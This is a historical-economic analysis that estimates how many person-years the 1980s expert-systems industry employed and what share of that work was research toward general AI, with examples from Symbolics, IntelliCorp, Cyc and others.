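The evidence is best for the main vendors, which employed a few dozen people in 1980. If their staff grew from 50 to the 1984 total by the same percentage each year, they employed an average of about 230 people from 1980 to 1983. Growth by the same number of people each year would give an average of 450, which is the high estimate. The averages for 1984 to 1988 come from the vendor totals for those years. The averages for later years are based on an assumed steady fall to between 800 and 1,200 people in 1993. That range is about three-quarters of the number of people that the Commerce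 Department's figure for vendor sales would support, because smaller firms made some of those sales.

The four public companies provide a rough check on those later years. Their revenue and losses add up to spending of about $97 million a year, enough for 640 to 970 employees. The central estimate of 1,420 for all the main vendors is reasonable if the other large firms employed several hundred more.

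#### Smaller vendors and defense contractors

The vendor table leaves out many small firms and the defense companies that built AI systems under contract. INPUT wrote in early 1985 that government contractors dominated the AI market. The five vendors it profiled averaged $37,000 in sales per employee. At that rate, the 440 to 620 people at the main software vendors in 1984 would have brought in $16 million to $23 million of the $65 million market. At $100,000 in sales per person, the remaining $42 million to $49 million would support about 420 to 490 people elsewhere.

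The central estimate is 600 people a year from 1984 to 1988, to allow for growth, and 500 a year after that, when DARPA was cutting its spending. The low and high estimates are guesses.

Military funding gives a loose upper limit on the size of this group. Phillips writes that the Strategic Computing Program gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI. That is probably too high, since industry's share of the program's planned budget was about $600 million. Even if all of that had gone to staff, it would have paid for only 4,000 to 6,000 person-years, some of them at vendors already counted in the total.

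#### In-house groups

The central estimate for the late 1980s is 2,000 people, which is near the middle of the 1,000 to 3,900 range and close to the total from the Commerce Department's split when government groups are added. There were far fewer in-house staff at the start of the boom. INPUT wrote in early 1985 that Fortune 500 companies lacked the expertise to develop expert systems themselves and that very few systems were in operation.

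The calculation therefore uses a guess of only 50 to 200 people a year for 1980 to 1983. It then assumes that in-house groups had a fifth of their eventual staff in 1984, reached full size in 1988 and stayed that size until 1993. Constant size after 1988 is doubtful for any single company, because groups often closed, but the Commerce Department's figures for 1993 are consistent with a total that had not changed much.

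| Average staff per year: low / central / high | 1980–83 | 1984–88 | 1989–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US vendors | 200 / 230 / 450 | 1,370 / 1,830 / 2,290 | 1,060 / 1,420 / 1,780 |
| Smaller US vendors and defense contractors | 50 / 100 / 250 | 300 / 600 / 1,000 | 250 / 500 / 800 |
| US in-house groups | 50 / 100 / 200 | 600 / 1,200 / 2,340 | 1,000 / 2,000 / 3,900 |

The first period lasts four years and the other two last five each. For the main vendors, for example, the central estimate is

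4 × 230 + 5 × 1,830 + 5 × 1,420 = 17,170 person-years.

The three American groups add up to about 39,500 person-years in the central case. Of these, about 6,200 were at makers of Lisp machines. Multiplying the other 33,300 by 0.4 gives 13,300 person-years outside the United States.

#### Removing the overlap

Double counting is most likely at aerospace companies, where the same people could be counted both as defense contractors and as members of an in-house group. Professors with part-time roles at vendors and the foreign staff of American companies could also be counted twice. The 400 people at DEC's AI center, who could have caused a larger overlap, are counted only among the in-house groups.

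Nobody can measure the remaining overlap without lists of names. The low estimate subtracts 10 percent for it, the central estimate 5 percent, and the high estimate nothing.

| Person-years, 1980–1993 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US vendors | 13,000 | 17,200 | 22,200 |
| Smaller US vendors and defense contractors | 3,000 | 5,900 | 10,000 |
| US in-house groups | 8,200 | 16,400 | 32,000 |
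| Outside the United States | 5,900 | 13,300 | 28,000 |
| Overlap | −3,000 | −2,600 | 0 |
| **Total, rounded** | **27,000** | **50,000** | **92,000** |

About half of the American person-years fall after 1988, when the boom was supposedly over. This is partly because the in-house groups were still small when the vendors were most famous. A count that stopped at LMI's bankruptcy in 1987 would miss most of the work.

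The total excludes university laboratories and research consortia. Including MCC, the Texas consortium, would add 4,500 person-years if it kept its reported size of 450 people for ten years. But not all of that was AI work, and a forecaster who counts academic and laboratory researchers separately may already have included the AI portion.

#### Checks on the American headcount

For 1988, the same assumptions give about 4,400 people in the United States after removing the overlap, with a range of 2,500 to 7,600. AAAI had an estimated 3,400 to 8,800 members in American industry around that time. The two ranges agree fairly well, though membership is only a loose guide to employment.

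The central estimate for 1984, about 2,000 people in all jobs, is also consistent with a remark in INPUT's European study. The study quotes an executive at Carnegie Group as saying, in about that year, that the United States had "less than a thousand" knowledge engineers with real skills and experience. About 25 of IntelliCorp's 94 employees were knowledge engineers. If the same proportion held across the industry, roughly 530 of the 2,000 were knowledge engineers. The executive was giving an impression, and worked for a firm that profited from the shortage, but a workforce several times larger would be hard to reconcile with the remark.

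### The assumption that moves the total most

The size of the in-house groups affects the total more than any other assumption. With the other assumptions at their central values, the low in-house estimate gives a total of 39,000 person-years and the high one gives 71,000. Part of this difference comes from the estimate for other countries, which scales with the American one.

Changing any other assumption has a much smaller effect:

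| Assumption changed from low to high | Resulting total |
|---|---|
| US in-house groups | 39,000–71,000 |
| Main US vendors | 45,000–56,000 |
| Smaller vendors and defense contractors | 46,000–56,000 |
| Ratio of foreign to American staff | 47,000–53,000 |

The total would reach 27,000 or 92,000 only if every assumption were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a standard way to combine them is to square each one's effect on the total, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a narrower range of about 37,000 to 73,000. But the errors aren't completely independent, because several estimates use the same yearly cost per employee, $100,000 to $150,000. If the true cost was lower, the vendors, contractors and in-house groups could all have been larger than the central estimates.

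Better figures for Symbolics or Teknowledge would therefore do little to narrow the range. Staff lists from IBM, Boeing, General Motors and a sample of banks would help much more, particularly if they showed how many people still worked on expert systems in 1990 or 1993.

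## What the staff did and what research came of it

Most people in the expert-systems industry sold, supported or adapted software, or built systems for particular customers. At four software vendors with good staff records, a little over half the employees had technical or customer-support jobs, and few of those people were looking for new methods. Vendors published only about one paper per hundred employees at the main American AI conference of 1986. Other companies, mainly those with research laboratories, contributed roughly twice as many.

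### Jobs at the software vendors

INPUT recorded how four vendors divided their staff in late 1984 and early 1985. Intelligent Business Systems called its developers "systems engineering and application development" staff, but they appear in the research and development column here because they did much the same work.

| Vendor | Total | Marketing and sales | Customer services and support | Research and development | Administration |
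|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICorp | 54 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Cognitive Systems | 23 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Intelligent Business Systems | 26 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Teknowledge | 105 | About 50, with administration | About 55, with research and development | | |

About 118 of the 208 employees, or 57 percent, worked in development, services or support. That figure slightly overstates the share of technical staff, because customer support could include people who taught courses but didn't program. Three of the four firms sold mainly to people who wanted to question a computer in English or needed other custom software, so they may not be typical of firms that sold shells.

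For IntelliCorp, INPUT gives only one job figure. About 25 of its 94 employees were knowledge engineers who built expert systems for customers.

The firms' equipment gives a rough check on these numbers. IntelliCorp had 30 Lisp machines, each normally used by one person at a time, so no more than about a third of its staff could have been programming on them at once. Cognitive Systems had 15 Apollo workstations, about one for each of its 14 people in research and development.

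#### Why "research and development" mostly meant products

Businesses usually record the cost of designing, writing and testing a new product as research and development, even if the work discovers nothing. At Cognitive Systems, the category seems to have included work for clients too. The company earned 90 percent of its revenue from professional services but had only one employee in its services department, so the 14 people in research and development must have done most of the paid work. This work included a stock-advice system for a Belgian bank and a program that read ships' telexes for the US Coast Guard. Their methods came from Roger Schank's laboratory at Yale, and some of the projects may have improved them, but the clients were paying for working systems.

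Larry Harris spent about six years developing AICorp's English-language query program before the company began selling it in 1981. When he started, getting a computer to understand ordinary questions about a database was still a research problem. By 1985 the company mainly planned to connect the program to more databases and to personal computers, which was useful work but produced little new knowledge about language.

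IntelliCorp spent about $1.3 million on research and development in fiscal 1984, or 64 percent of its revenue. The percentage was high mainly because sales were low. Two years earlier it had been 176 percent, on revenue of $131,000. INPUT describes the 1984 spending as product development, mostly on KEE and the company's genetics software. IntelliCorp spent more, about $1.8 million, on marketing and administration that year.

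#### What founders and managers remember

Mark Fox told the Computer History Museum that Carnegie Group began with custom projects and no products. Many clients had no particular problem to solve and just wanted to see whether AI would be useful to them. Phillips reports that custom software still brought in 90 percent of the company's revenue in 1986 and 70 percent in 1990.

Denny Brown, who ran training at Teknowledge, remembered three business units: products and training, custom applications, and government research contracts. Custom applications made the most money. The training ranged from a one-day briefing for executives to a six-month program, which had 24 people at its largest. Doug Lenat, one of Teknowledge's founders, thought the industry had lowered its standards by training people less able than MYCIN's developers. He recalled one otherwise very smart person using a shell to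 write what amounted to low-level machine instructions. Lenat had long argued that expert systems needed a different foundation, so he was not a neutral judge, but his example shows that people could use an AI tool without doing AI.

Advanced Decision Systems did more research than most vendors. Brian McCune described its contracts as applied research and prototypes, which fell between basic research and finished products. Even so, the company reused one basic design from Hearsay-II two or three dozen times over 12 years. Hearsay-II was a speech-understanding program from Carnegie Mellon in which separate modules posted partial conclusions to a shared workspace. The company's first project used the design to identify ships from blurry radar images. Adapting it to another kind of sensor could be difficult, but later adaptations probably taught less about AI than the first.

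Inference's consulting unit earned most of the company's revenue and all of its profit from 1988 to 1990. In 1990 a research group within that unit began to study case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding and adapting the solution to an old one. Yale's William Bain had already presented a case-based system at the 1986 AAAI conference, but Inference turned the idea into a successful product for customer-service centers.

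#### Designers and factory workers at Symbolics

A hardware company also needed factory workers. Symbolics designed its machines and software in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and manufactured them in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles. According to Phillips, it made between 1,000 and 2,000 of its main model, the 3600, all on the West Coast. She doesn't say how many people worked at each site, so the company's headcount can't be divided into designers and factory workers.

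The designers didn't all work on AI either. Phillips writes that they spread their efforts across displays, printers and other equipment. Symbolics also had a Graphics Division that sold complete animation systems, according to SIGGRAPH's history archives. In a technical summary of its products, Symbolics listed film and video animation, financial analysis and industrial automation as typical uses of its computers.

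Much of the original research predated Symbolics. The company's *LM 2 Product Annoucement* (1980) credited its first computer to 15 years of research by the founders at MIT's AI laboratory.

### A project from interviews to upkeep

Schlumberger's Dipmeter Advisor is a good example of how people built an expert system and where they might learn something new. Schlumberger lowers instruments into boreholes for oil companies. One instrument measures the tilt of the rock layers around the hole, and the program used these measurements to infer the geology farther away, such as whether there was a fault.

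#### Interviews and rules

The project began because Schlumberger's best interpreter of these measurements, Al Gilbreath, was about to retire, and the company feared that its junior staff could not match him. Lenat, who worked on the program, told the Computer History Museum that capturing even a fraction of Gilbreath's extra skill would have been worth the cost. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp remembered a similar project at 3M, where one man knew far more than anyone else about adhesives.

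Recording what an expert knows can be hard, because experts often can't explain their decisions in a form that a programmer can use, but it doesn't usually produce a new AI method. A new method is more likely when the expert's reasoning doesn't fit the available kinds of rules. For example, one of MYCIN's rules says that certain findings in a badly burned patient with meningitis are "suggestive evidence" of a particular bacterium. MYCIN's developers needed a way to combine several pieces of uncertain evidence, and working one out was research. A company that later bought a shell based on MYCIN got the method with it.

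#### Testing

When the program's answers on test cases differ from the expert's, the knowledge engineer usually adds a condition to a rule or writes another rule, but occasionally the mistakes have a deeper cause.

The Dipmeter Advisor's rules reasoned about meaningful patterns that other software had first found in the instrument readings. Reid Smith, who worked on the system, said that a big improvement in this pattern-finding software did more for the program's performance than anything else. That improvement was technical progress in signal processing rather than in reasoning with rules.

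Gilbreath knew the Gulf Coast best, and his knowledge also applied to similar rocks in the Niger Delta, but not to the reefs of western Canada. Writing rules for Canada would have meant finding another expert and repeating much of the work, even though the inference engine could stay the same.

#### Integration and delivery

Smith and his colleagues spent most of their time getting data in and out of the program, linking it to other machines and making it run on computers that local staff could look after. Smith wrote the graphics himself and thought they might have had a bigger impact than anything else in the system.

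The first version ran on Xerox Lisp machines, which Schlumberger could not realistically support in 150 countries. Smith told the Computer History Museum that the company's use of such software spread widely only after programmers rewrote it in C++ for ordinary computers. Advanced Decision Systems wrote a document-search program in Lisp, but its clients didn't know how to maintain Lisp, so the company rewrote the program in C, which also made it much faster. Both jobs required good programmers, but the new versions were meant to do the same thing as the old ones.

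#### Upkeep

Maintenance was mostly routine too. DEC's staff, for example, had to revise half of XCON's rules every year. But maintenance could also reveal problems that deserved research. Lenat worried that each new rule would take longer to add than the last, because someone had to check it against the existing rules for conflicts.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a knowledge engineer spends one minute comparing a new rule with each existing one. Building a system of *n* rules then takes

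*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 minutes of comparisons.

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 4 person-years for 1,000 rules and about 420 for 10,000. The work would have grown this fast on few real projects, because teams saved time by dividing rules into groups that didn't affect each other. But a team that found a general way around the problem would have helped everyone who built large systems.

#### Projects that produced new methods

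A few projects needed new research from the start. NASA took one to two months to prepare a space shuttle for its next flight, which cost more than $1 million a day. One manager planned the work by hand on long sheets of paper. The schedule had many constraints. For instance, nobody else could be in the area while workers used toxic glue to attach replacement heat-resistant tiles.

Monte Zweben's team at NASA learned how two of these managers made decisions and used the managers' rules of thumb to guide a new scheduling program. A user could stop the program at any time and still get a workable schedule, though not necessarily the best one. Friedland, who was also at NASA, told the Computer History Museum that the team's papers won several awards and that the system was in full use about six months after the research. The system saved at least $2 million per shuttle in weekend overtime.

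A much smaller project also produced something new. Some years after the boom, about one and a half people at the copier company Ricoh spent a year or two on a help-desk system that suggested what to ask the customer and offered to open the relevant manual page before the operator searched for it. Ricoh used it for ten years. Peter Hart, who described the project, called it simple and low-end but said it included some new technology. So the number of people on a project is a poor guide to how much research they did.

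### Company papers at the 1986 AAAI conference

Published papers measure research more directly. AAAI's 1986 conference received 817 submissions, about twice as many as in 1984. AAAI (2023) reports that the program committee accepted 187 of them, or 23 percent, and "explicitly rejected papers that were simply implementations of current technology". A company could not get a paper accepted just for building a profitable system with a shell.

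AAAI divided the conference into a science track, for papers on the principles of intelligence in people and machines, and an engineering track, for papers on applying those principles. Papers in both tracks had to make an original contribution.

The employers of the program committee's members indicate where established researchers worked. This count leaves out the chairs and treats companies that mainly sold AI software or hardware, or closely related products, as vendors:

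| Employer | Engineering | Science | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 6 | 1 | 7 | 12.5% |
| Other companies | 6 | 8 | 14 | 25% |
| Universities | 6 | 21 | 27 | 48% |
| Nonprofit research organizations | 2 | 5 | 7 | 12.5% |
| None listed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% |

All the vendors' members were on the engineering side except Guy Steele of Thinking Machines, which made parallel computers. Those on the engineering side came from Teknowledge, Syntelligence, Symbolics, Applied Expert Systems, Aion and Silma, a maker of robot-programming software. The other companies' members worked mostly at large research laboratories, including those of AT&T, IBM, Xerox and Schlumberger.

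AAAI considered eight papers for its prizes, of which two won and six were other nominees. Five came from universities and one from a vendor, Quintus, which sold the programming language Prolog. The other two came from Schlumberger's laboratory and from BBN, a company that did a lot of research under contract. Vendors and other companies each had the same share of the papers as of the committee, while universities had a larger share.

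If all 187 accepted papers followed this pattern, about 23 had authors at vendors and 47 had authors at other companies. The company shares agree exactly partly by luck. With only eight prize papers, the true share from companies could have been anywhere from about a tenth to three-quarters, and committee members are not a random sample of authors. A range of 10 to 40 vendor papers is therefore more realistic than the single figure of 23. ML Anthology's *AAAI 1986* lists 199 papers, perhaps because it includes invited ones, but that total would add only a few papers to either estimate.

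The main vendors had an estimated 1,600 to 2,700 employees in mid-1986. Dividing the middle of that range by 23 papers gives roughly one paper for every 95 employees, although with the wider range of papers it could be anywhere from one for every 40 to one for every 270. Even one for every 40 suggests that publishing research was a small part of what vendors did.

Research was still a larger part of the staff's work than one conference can show. Researchers also published in journals and at other meetings, and a vendor might keep a valuable method secret. Some people with jobs at both a vendor and a university listed only the university. Fox and John McDermott, for example, appear on the committee as Carnegie Mellon professors even though both had founded Carnegie Group. But a paper could also report work its author had done at a university before joining a company.

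### Four technical results from industry

Counting papers gives a minor improvement the same weight as an important idea. Four of the best-known results from companies in this period show how much the value of the companies' research varied. Only two came from vendors' own staff, and all four built on earlier university work.

#### Assumption-based truth maintenance at Xerox

A reasoning program often has to draw conclusions from assumptions that may prove false, such as that a battery is charged. A truth-maintenance system records the reasons for each conclusion, so that the program can withdraw those that depended on a false assumption. An early version, which Jon Doyle developed at MIT in the late 1970s, worked with one consistent set of assumptions at a time.

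In 1986, Johan de Kleer of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center published a different approach, a system that keeps track of many sets of assumptions at once. It labels every conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. It also records the sets that lead to a contradiction and removes them from the labels.

Take a flashlight that won't light, and three assumptions:

- B: the battery is charged
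- W: the wiring is intact
- L: the bulb works

The conclusion "there is voltage at the bulb" has the label {B, W}, and "the flashlight lights up" has the label {B, W, L}. The flashlight is dark, so the system records {B, W, L} as contradictory, which means at least one of the three assumptions must be false. Then someone measures normal voltage at the bulb. The program no longer needs B or W to conclude that there is voltage, so L alone is enough to predict light. Because there is no light, {L} is contradictory and the bulb must be broken.

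The number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption, so 3 assumptions can be combined in 8 ways and 20 in more than a million. De Kleer's method saves a lot of work because the system doesn't have to examine each combination separately, though the labels can still become too long in difficult cases.

Vendors picked up the idea quickly. dblp's *5th AAAI 1986* lists a paper by Paul Morris and Robert Nado, both of IntelliCorp, on using such a system to represent actions. IntelliCorp also built the method into KEE. De Kleer and Brian Williams used the method to diagnose machines with several faults at once, and their work became an influential approach to automated diagnosis. Modern programs for solving logic problems also record combinations that have failed, but that technique comes more from Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman's 1977 work at MIT than from de Kleer's. Today's large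 language models don't use his labels.

#### Frames in KEE

KEE stored much of its knowledge in frames instead of rules. A frame describes a thing or a class of things and has slots for its properties. Marvin Minsky of MIT had proposed frames in 1974. In a 1985 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Richard Fikes and Tom Kehler of IntelliCorp explained how KEE used them.

A factory might have one frame for all pumps, another for coolant pumps and one for each individual pump. If the coolant-pump frame gives a maximum pressure, every coolant pump inherits that value unless its own frame gives a different one. If 200 pumps share the same 15 values, a knowledge engineer enters 15 values instead of 3,000. A slot can also accept only certain values, such as positive numbers, or start a small program when its value changes.

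Fikes and Kehler showed that frames could do some of the reasoning as well as store facts. KEE could work out by inheritance what a rule-based system would need many rules to conclude. It also stored the rules themselves in frames, so that a knowledge engineer could organize them by subject. This fits Phillips's account, in which Greg Clemenson, who was instrumental in building KEE at IntelliCorp, concentrated on representing knowledge and used a simple rule engine, while Teknowledge put more effort into the rules.

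KEE's combination of features was more original than the features themselves. The programming language Simula had inheritance in the 1960s, so its use in ordinary software did not originate with KEE. KEE's influence on later AI is also hard to separate from that of other frame systems, several of which came from universities.

In one line of work on frames that lasted, researchers tried to define exactly what a frame meant in logic, so that a program could prove its conclusions were correct. Peter Patel-Schneider of Schlumberger's laboratory had a paper on this question at the 1986 conference. In 2004 he and Patrick Hayes, who also worked at the laboratory in 1986, were among the editors of a standard for OWL, a language for describing concepts on the web. Databases in medicine and biology still use OWL, but it has had much less effect on recent AI than learning from large amounts of text.

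#### Garbage collection at Symbolics

Lisp programs constantly create small pieces of data and stop using them. A garbage collector finds the pieces the program can no longer reach and frees their memory. The simplest collectors examine everything in memory, which could make a large program pause for a long time.

David Moon of Symbolics described a faster garbage collector for the 3600 in 1984. It checked new data often and old data rarely, because most new data soon becomes useless while data that has lasted a long time tends to stay in use.

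Old data may refer to new data, so a collector that ignores old data completely may free something the program still needs. Symbolics solved this in hardware. Fritz Kunze of the Lisp company Franz told the Computer History Museum that a Lisp machine tagged every piece of data with its type. The hardware could therefore detect when a program stored a reference to new data, and it marked the page of memory where the reference was stored. The collector then had to search only the new data and the marked pages.

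In an invented example, a program has 50 megabytes of data, of which 2 megabytes are new, and the marked pages add up to 1 megabyte. The collector searches 3 megabytes instead of 50, which could make collection fast enough for people to keep working while it ran.

Moon didn't invent the general idea. Henry Lieberman and Carl Hewitt of MIT had published a similar proposal in 1983, and David Ungar at Berkeley developed a version in 1984 that needed no special hardware and so was easier to use on ordinary computers. Collectors that treat new and old data differently are now common in languages such as Java and JavaScript, and Python has used the idea for part of its memory management. Moon's area of research is therefore one of the most widely used of the four today, but it helps AI programmers in the same way as it helps other programmers.

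#### Cyc at MCC

Cyc was the most ambitious of the four projects and the only one whose main goal was to give computers general knowledge. Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, the research consortium in Texas. He thought that expert systems failed outside their narrow subjects because they lacked common sense. For example, a medical program might have hundreds of rules about infections but no rule against prescribing antibiotics to a patient who has died.

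Lenat planned to write down this shared knowledge once so that each new expert system could start with it. He thought this might make systems 10 or even 100 times cheaper to build. He also hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to acquire more by reading. Employees called ontological engineers entered the facts and rules by hand. Their daily work resembled that of knowledge engineers at Teknowledge, but they were trying to describe everyday life instead of one customer's problem.

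Before Cyc began, Lenat and other researchers estimated that it would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. It had used about 500 by 2001, an average of roughly 30 people a year. At that rate, the estimated work would take 33 to 100 years. From 1984 to 1993 the project would have used about 280 person-years, a small part of MCC's total staff time. According to an essay on neonvagabond.xyz, Cyc eventually took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million statements.

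The schedule was always much shorter than those figures suggest. The first plan was for ten years. Halfway through, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might be complete in another five. Phillips interviewed Ramanathan Guha in 1999, after Guha had left, and reports that a consumer product was then still about ten years away.

The two main accounts disagree about who paid for the early work. Phillips writes that the Pentagon funded MCC along with its member companies. Lenat, who was MCC's principal scientist and so in a good position to know, told the Computer History Museum that about 20 companies each paid $2 million to $3 million a year and that MCC took no government money until its last few years. By 1993 some of the companies funding Cyc were complaining about overhead of 300 percent. If that means three dollars of overhead for every dollar of direct cost, dividing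 Cyc's budget by a normal salary would greatly overestimate the size of its staff.

Lenat said that his team solved the three or four big problems he had originally seen in expert systems, then found about 136 others. The project, Cyc, moved to a separate company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for practical use, 31 years after they had begun. Large language models can now answer many of the everyday questions Lenat had in mind, but they learned to do so mainly from text that people had written for other reasons, not from Cyc's hand-written rules.

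## How much of the work counts as research toward general AI

About 2 percent of the industry's work from 1980 to 1993 was probably research toward general AI, or roughly 900 research-equivalent years out of an estimated 50,000 person-years. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 160 to 3,600 years. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about what counts as research toward general AI, not from the size of the workforce. Some leading researchers of the 1980s thought that writing down what people know was the main way to reach general AI, while others thought it would contribute almost nothing.

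The choice can change a forecast noticeably, but only if the forecaster gives the industry's work close to full weight. In a simple calculation with 100,000 past researcher-years and 100,000 still to come, counting all the industry's technical work lowers the chance of success from 50 percent to 43.5 percent. Counting only 900 researcher-years of it lowers the chance to 49.8 percent.

### The argument for counting most of it

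*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the best argument for counting most of the work as research. According to its Knowledge Principle, a program performs a complex task well mainly because it contains a lot of knowledge about that task. Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed that intelligence doesn't require any sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning. If both ideas are right, knowledge was what AI lacked, and the knowledge engineers who wrote it down were doing the field's most important work.

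Their main example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, they listed how many structures the program considered possible as its developers gave it more chemical knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Possible structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
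| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The last set of rules cut more than a million candidate structures to one. These rules also let the program use another kind of measurement, so the drop didn't come from knowledge alone. But a faster computer or a better search could not have ruled out the other structures without additional knowledge or measurements of this kind.

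Lenat and Feigenbaum did not regard most commercial work as research. They thought a builder could learn about intelligence from a program only if the program might behave unexpectedly. In their view, most expert-systems work used the computer as "an engineering workhorse".

They also explained why knowledge from many expert systems would not add up to general knowledge. Suppose someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. A person can see that the machine is still safe for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through. A factory-scheduling program would probably have no way to represent the hole, because its builders left out everything about the machine that scheduling didn't require. Another team would have left out different things, so joining the two programs would not fill the gaps.

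Their estimate of the work needed to build a broad base of everyday knowledge also suggests that they saw ordinary knowledge encoding as a different kind of work. They estimated about 200 person-years, while the industry did about 50,000 person-years of work in total. Even if only a tenth of that went into encoding knowledge, it would be 5,000 person-years, or 25 times their estimate. Cyc's later history showed that the estimate was much too low.

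A weaker version of their argument, that practice can teach a science something, is more convincing. Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) described knowledge engineering as an art and AI as "its parent science", and used working systems to illustrate both. DEC, for example, learned from XCON how hard a large set of rules is to change. That is a reason to count the projects from which someone drew a general lesson, but not every project that produced a useful program.

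### The argument for counting almost none

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who invented Lisp, thought expert systems lacked the most important kind of knowledge, common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually didn't recognize their own limits.

McCarthy's example was MYCIN. If a physician told the program that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN had no concept of illness or death. It also never compared patients, so modifying it to learn from experience would have been difficult. More rules about antibiotics would not have solved these problems. McCarthy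 considered common sense the key problem in AI and thought far too few scientists were working on it.

McCarthy was blunter that September in a draft for a committee on basic research. *Basic research in AI committee* (McCarthy, 1984) said that almost all the new effort at companies went into applying existing technology, and that few if any companies did basic science. He wanted companies to pay for more research, so he had a reason to stress how little they did. But the small number of vendor papers at the 1986 AAAI conference supports his claim.

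In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton objected to hand-built knowledge more generally, citing the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress leveled off, and methods that could use much more computing power did better. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for instance, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.

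On Sutton's view, the knowledge the industry encoded would have contributed little to general AI even if it had been complete and correct. But the same objection applies to McCarthy's own research, because he wanted to express common-sense facts in formal logic, which is another way of building in knowledge by hand. A forecaster who leaves out the industry for Sutton's reason should therefore also leave out much of what universities did in the 1980s.

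McCarthy thought that some of the encoded knowledge might last. In a letter to Lenat and Feigenbaum about a draft of their paper, McCarthy (1987) asked whether programmers would have to rewrite every expert system every five years. He guessed that AI needed a new foundation but that MYCIN's rules "could be salvaged" and moved to it more or less intact. This was only a guess, and the rules were about medicine, but it is a reason to give the encoding some value.

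Sutton's argument has a different weakness when applied to forecasts. A forecaster who measures past effort wants to know how hard people have tried without succeeding, and that effort includes work that followed a mistaken idea. Leaving this work out because it failed would make general AI look easier than it was, since the count would include only work that turned out to help. The better reason to leave out most of the industry's work is that its staff weren't trying to build general AI, which can be judged without knowing which methods later succeeded.

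Another problem is that a count of only the work people called AI could include a bank's knowledge engineers but miss some of the people whose methods mattered most later. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the work on neural networks that led to today's AI was already under way in the 1980s, but researchers pursued it under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

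### Three jobs under the Frascati Manual

Neither extreme fits all the jobs in the industry, so it makes sense to count part of the work. The Frascati Manual, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes for government statisticians, has five tests for telling research and development from other work. The work must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic and transferable, and it has to pass all five. The current wording dates from 2015, so companies in the 1980s didn't use it, but it works well enough on their jobs:

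| Test | Writing a shell | Encoding a credit-approval system | Selling the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel: aims at new findings | Yes, if no existing shell can do the same | Usually not: new to the customer, not to the field | No |
| Creative: uses original ideas that aren't obvious | Often | Sometimes | Not in a scientific sense |
| Uncertain: nobody knows beforehand whether it will work or what it will take | Yes for a new design, less for a new version | Partly | Only whether the customer will buy |
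| Systematic: has a plan and a budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transferable: others can use or reproduce the result | Yes | Only a little | No |

Writing a shell counts as research when the programmers are trying something new. EMYCIN counts, because nobody knew at first whether an inference engine designed for medicine would work on other subjects. IntelliCorp's early work combining frames and rules in KEE probably counts too. Moving a finished shell to another brand of computer would not count, because it isn't new in that sense, even though the same programmers might do it the following year.

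The credit-approval system is a closer case, because when Inference built the prototype for American Express, it couldn't be sure that 520 rules would capture how the company's staff made decisions. But the uncertainty was mostly about those particular decisions, not about a method. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that typical systems were "sharply focused on a single task" and often didn't specify the limits of their knowledge. Another lender would have had to find out where the rules stopped applying before it could safely reuse them.

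Part of a project can still be research. Suppose six people spend six months on a credit-approval system, and one of them spends two of those months developing a new way to resolve conflicts between rules. The project takes 3 person-years, of which about 6 percent is research. Counting the whole project would overstate the research by a factor of 18, while leaving it out would miss two months of research.

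Selling expert systems doesn't count as research. A salesperson might report a customer's problem that later inspired a new method, but the research would begin when somebody started to work on the problem. Maintenance was mostly routine, so it usually doesn't count either, even though it could occupy many people. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

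The manual's tests, however, are unrelated to general AI. NASA's shuttle-scheduling program needed a new method and would have passed all five, but people could have scheduled shuttles without getting closer to a machine that understands a newspaper. An estimate of research toward general AI should therefore be reduced further to account for work of this kind.

### Researchers who left basic work

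The industry may also have reduced basic research by hiring the people who did it. Roger Schank of Yale, who had started companies himself, made this complaint at AAAI's 1984 conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reports the discussion. Schank said that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard problems and that science had become "the least appealing job on the market". Startups offered good money, and big companies offered a rest from raising grants and running a laboratory.

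He also complained that the new AI groups at large companies consisted mostly of people without AI training, some of whom had only read a book on the subject. If he was right, few of those people had left basic research to join. Basic research would have lost the most people to the startups, whose founders came from university laboratories.

Funding for basic research is harder to judge. At the same meeting, Ron Ohlander of DARPA said that the agency was still funding its basic AI program at the same level. McCarthy wrote in his draft a few weeks later that Congress had just cut $21 million from the program. Both men could have been right at the time, and neither blamed the companies' hiring for a loss of funds. But McCarthy said the cut was made because AI had become a usable technology, so the industry's apparent success may have harmed basic research more than its job offers did.

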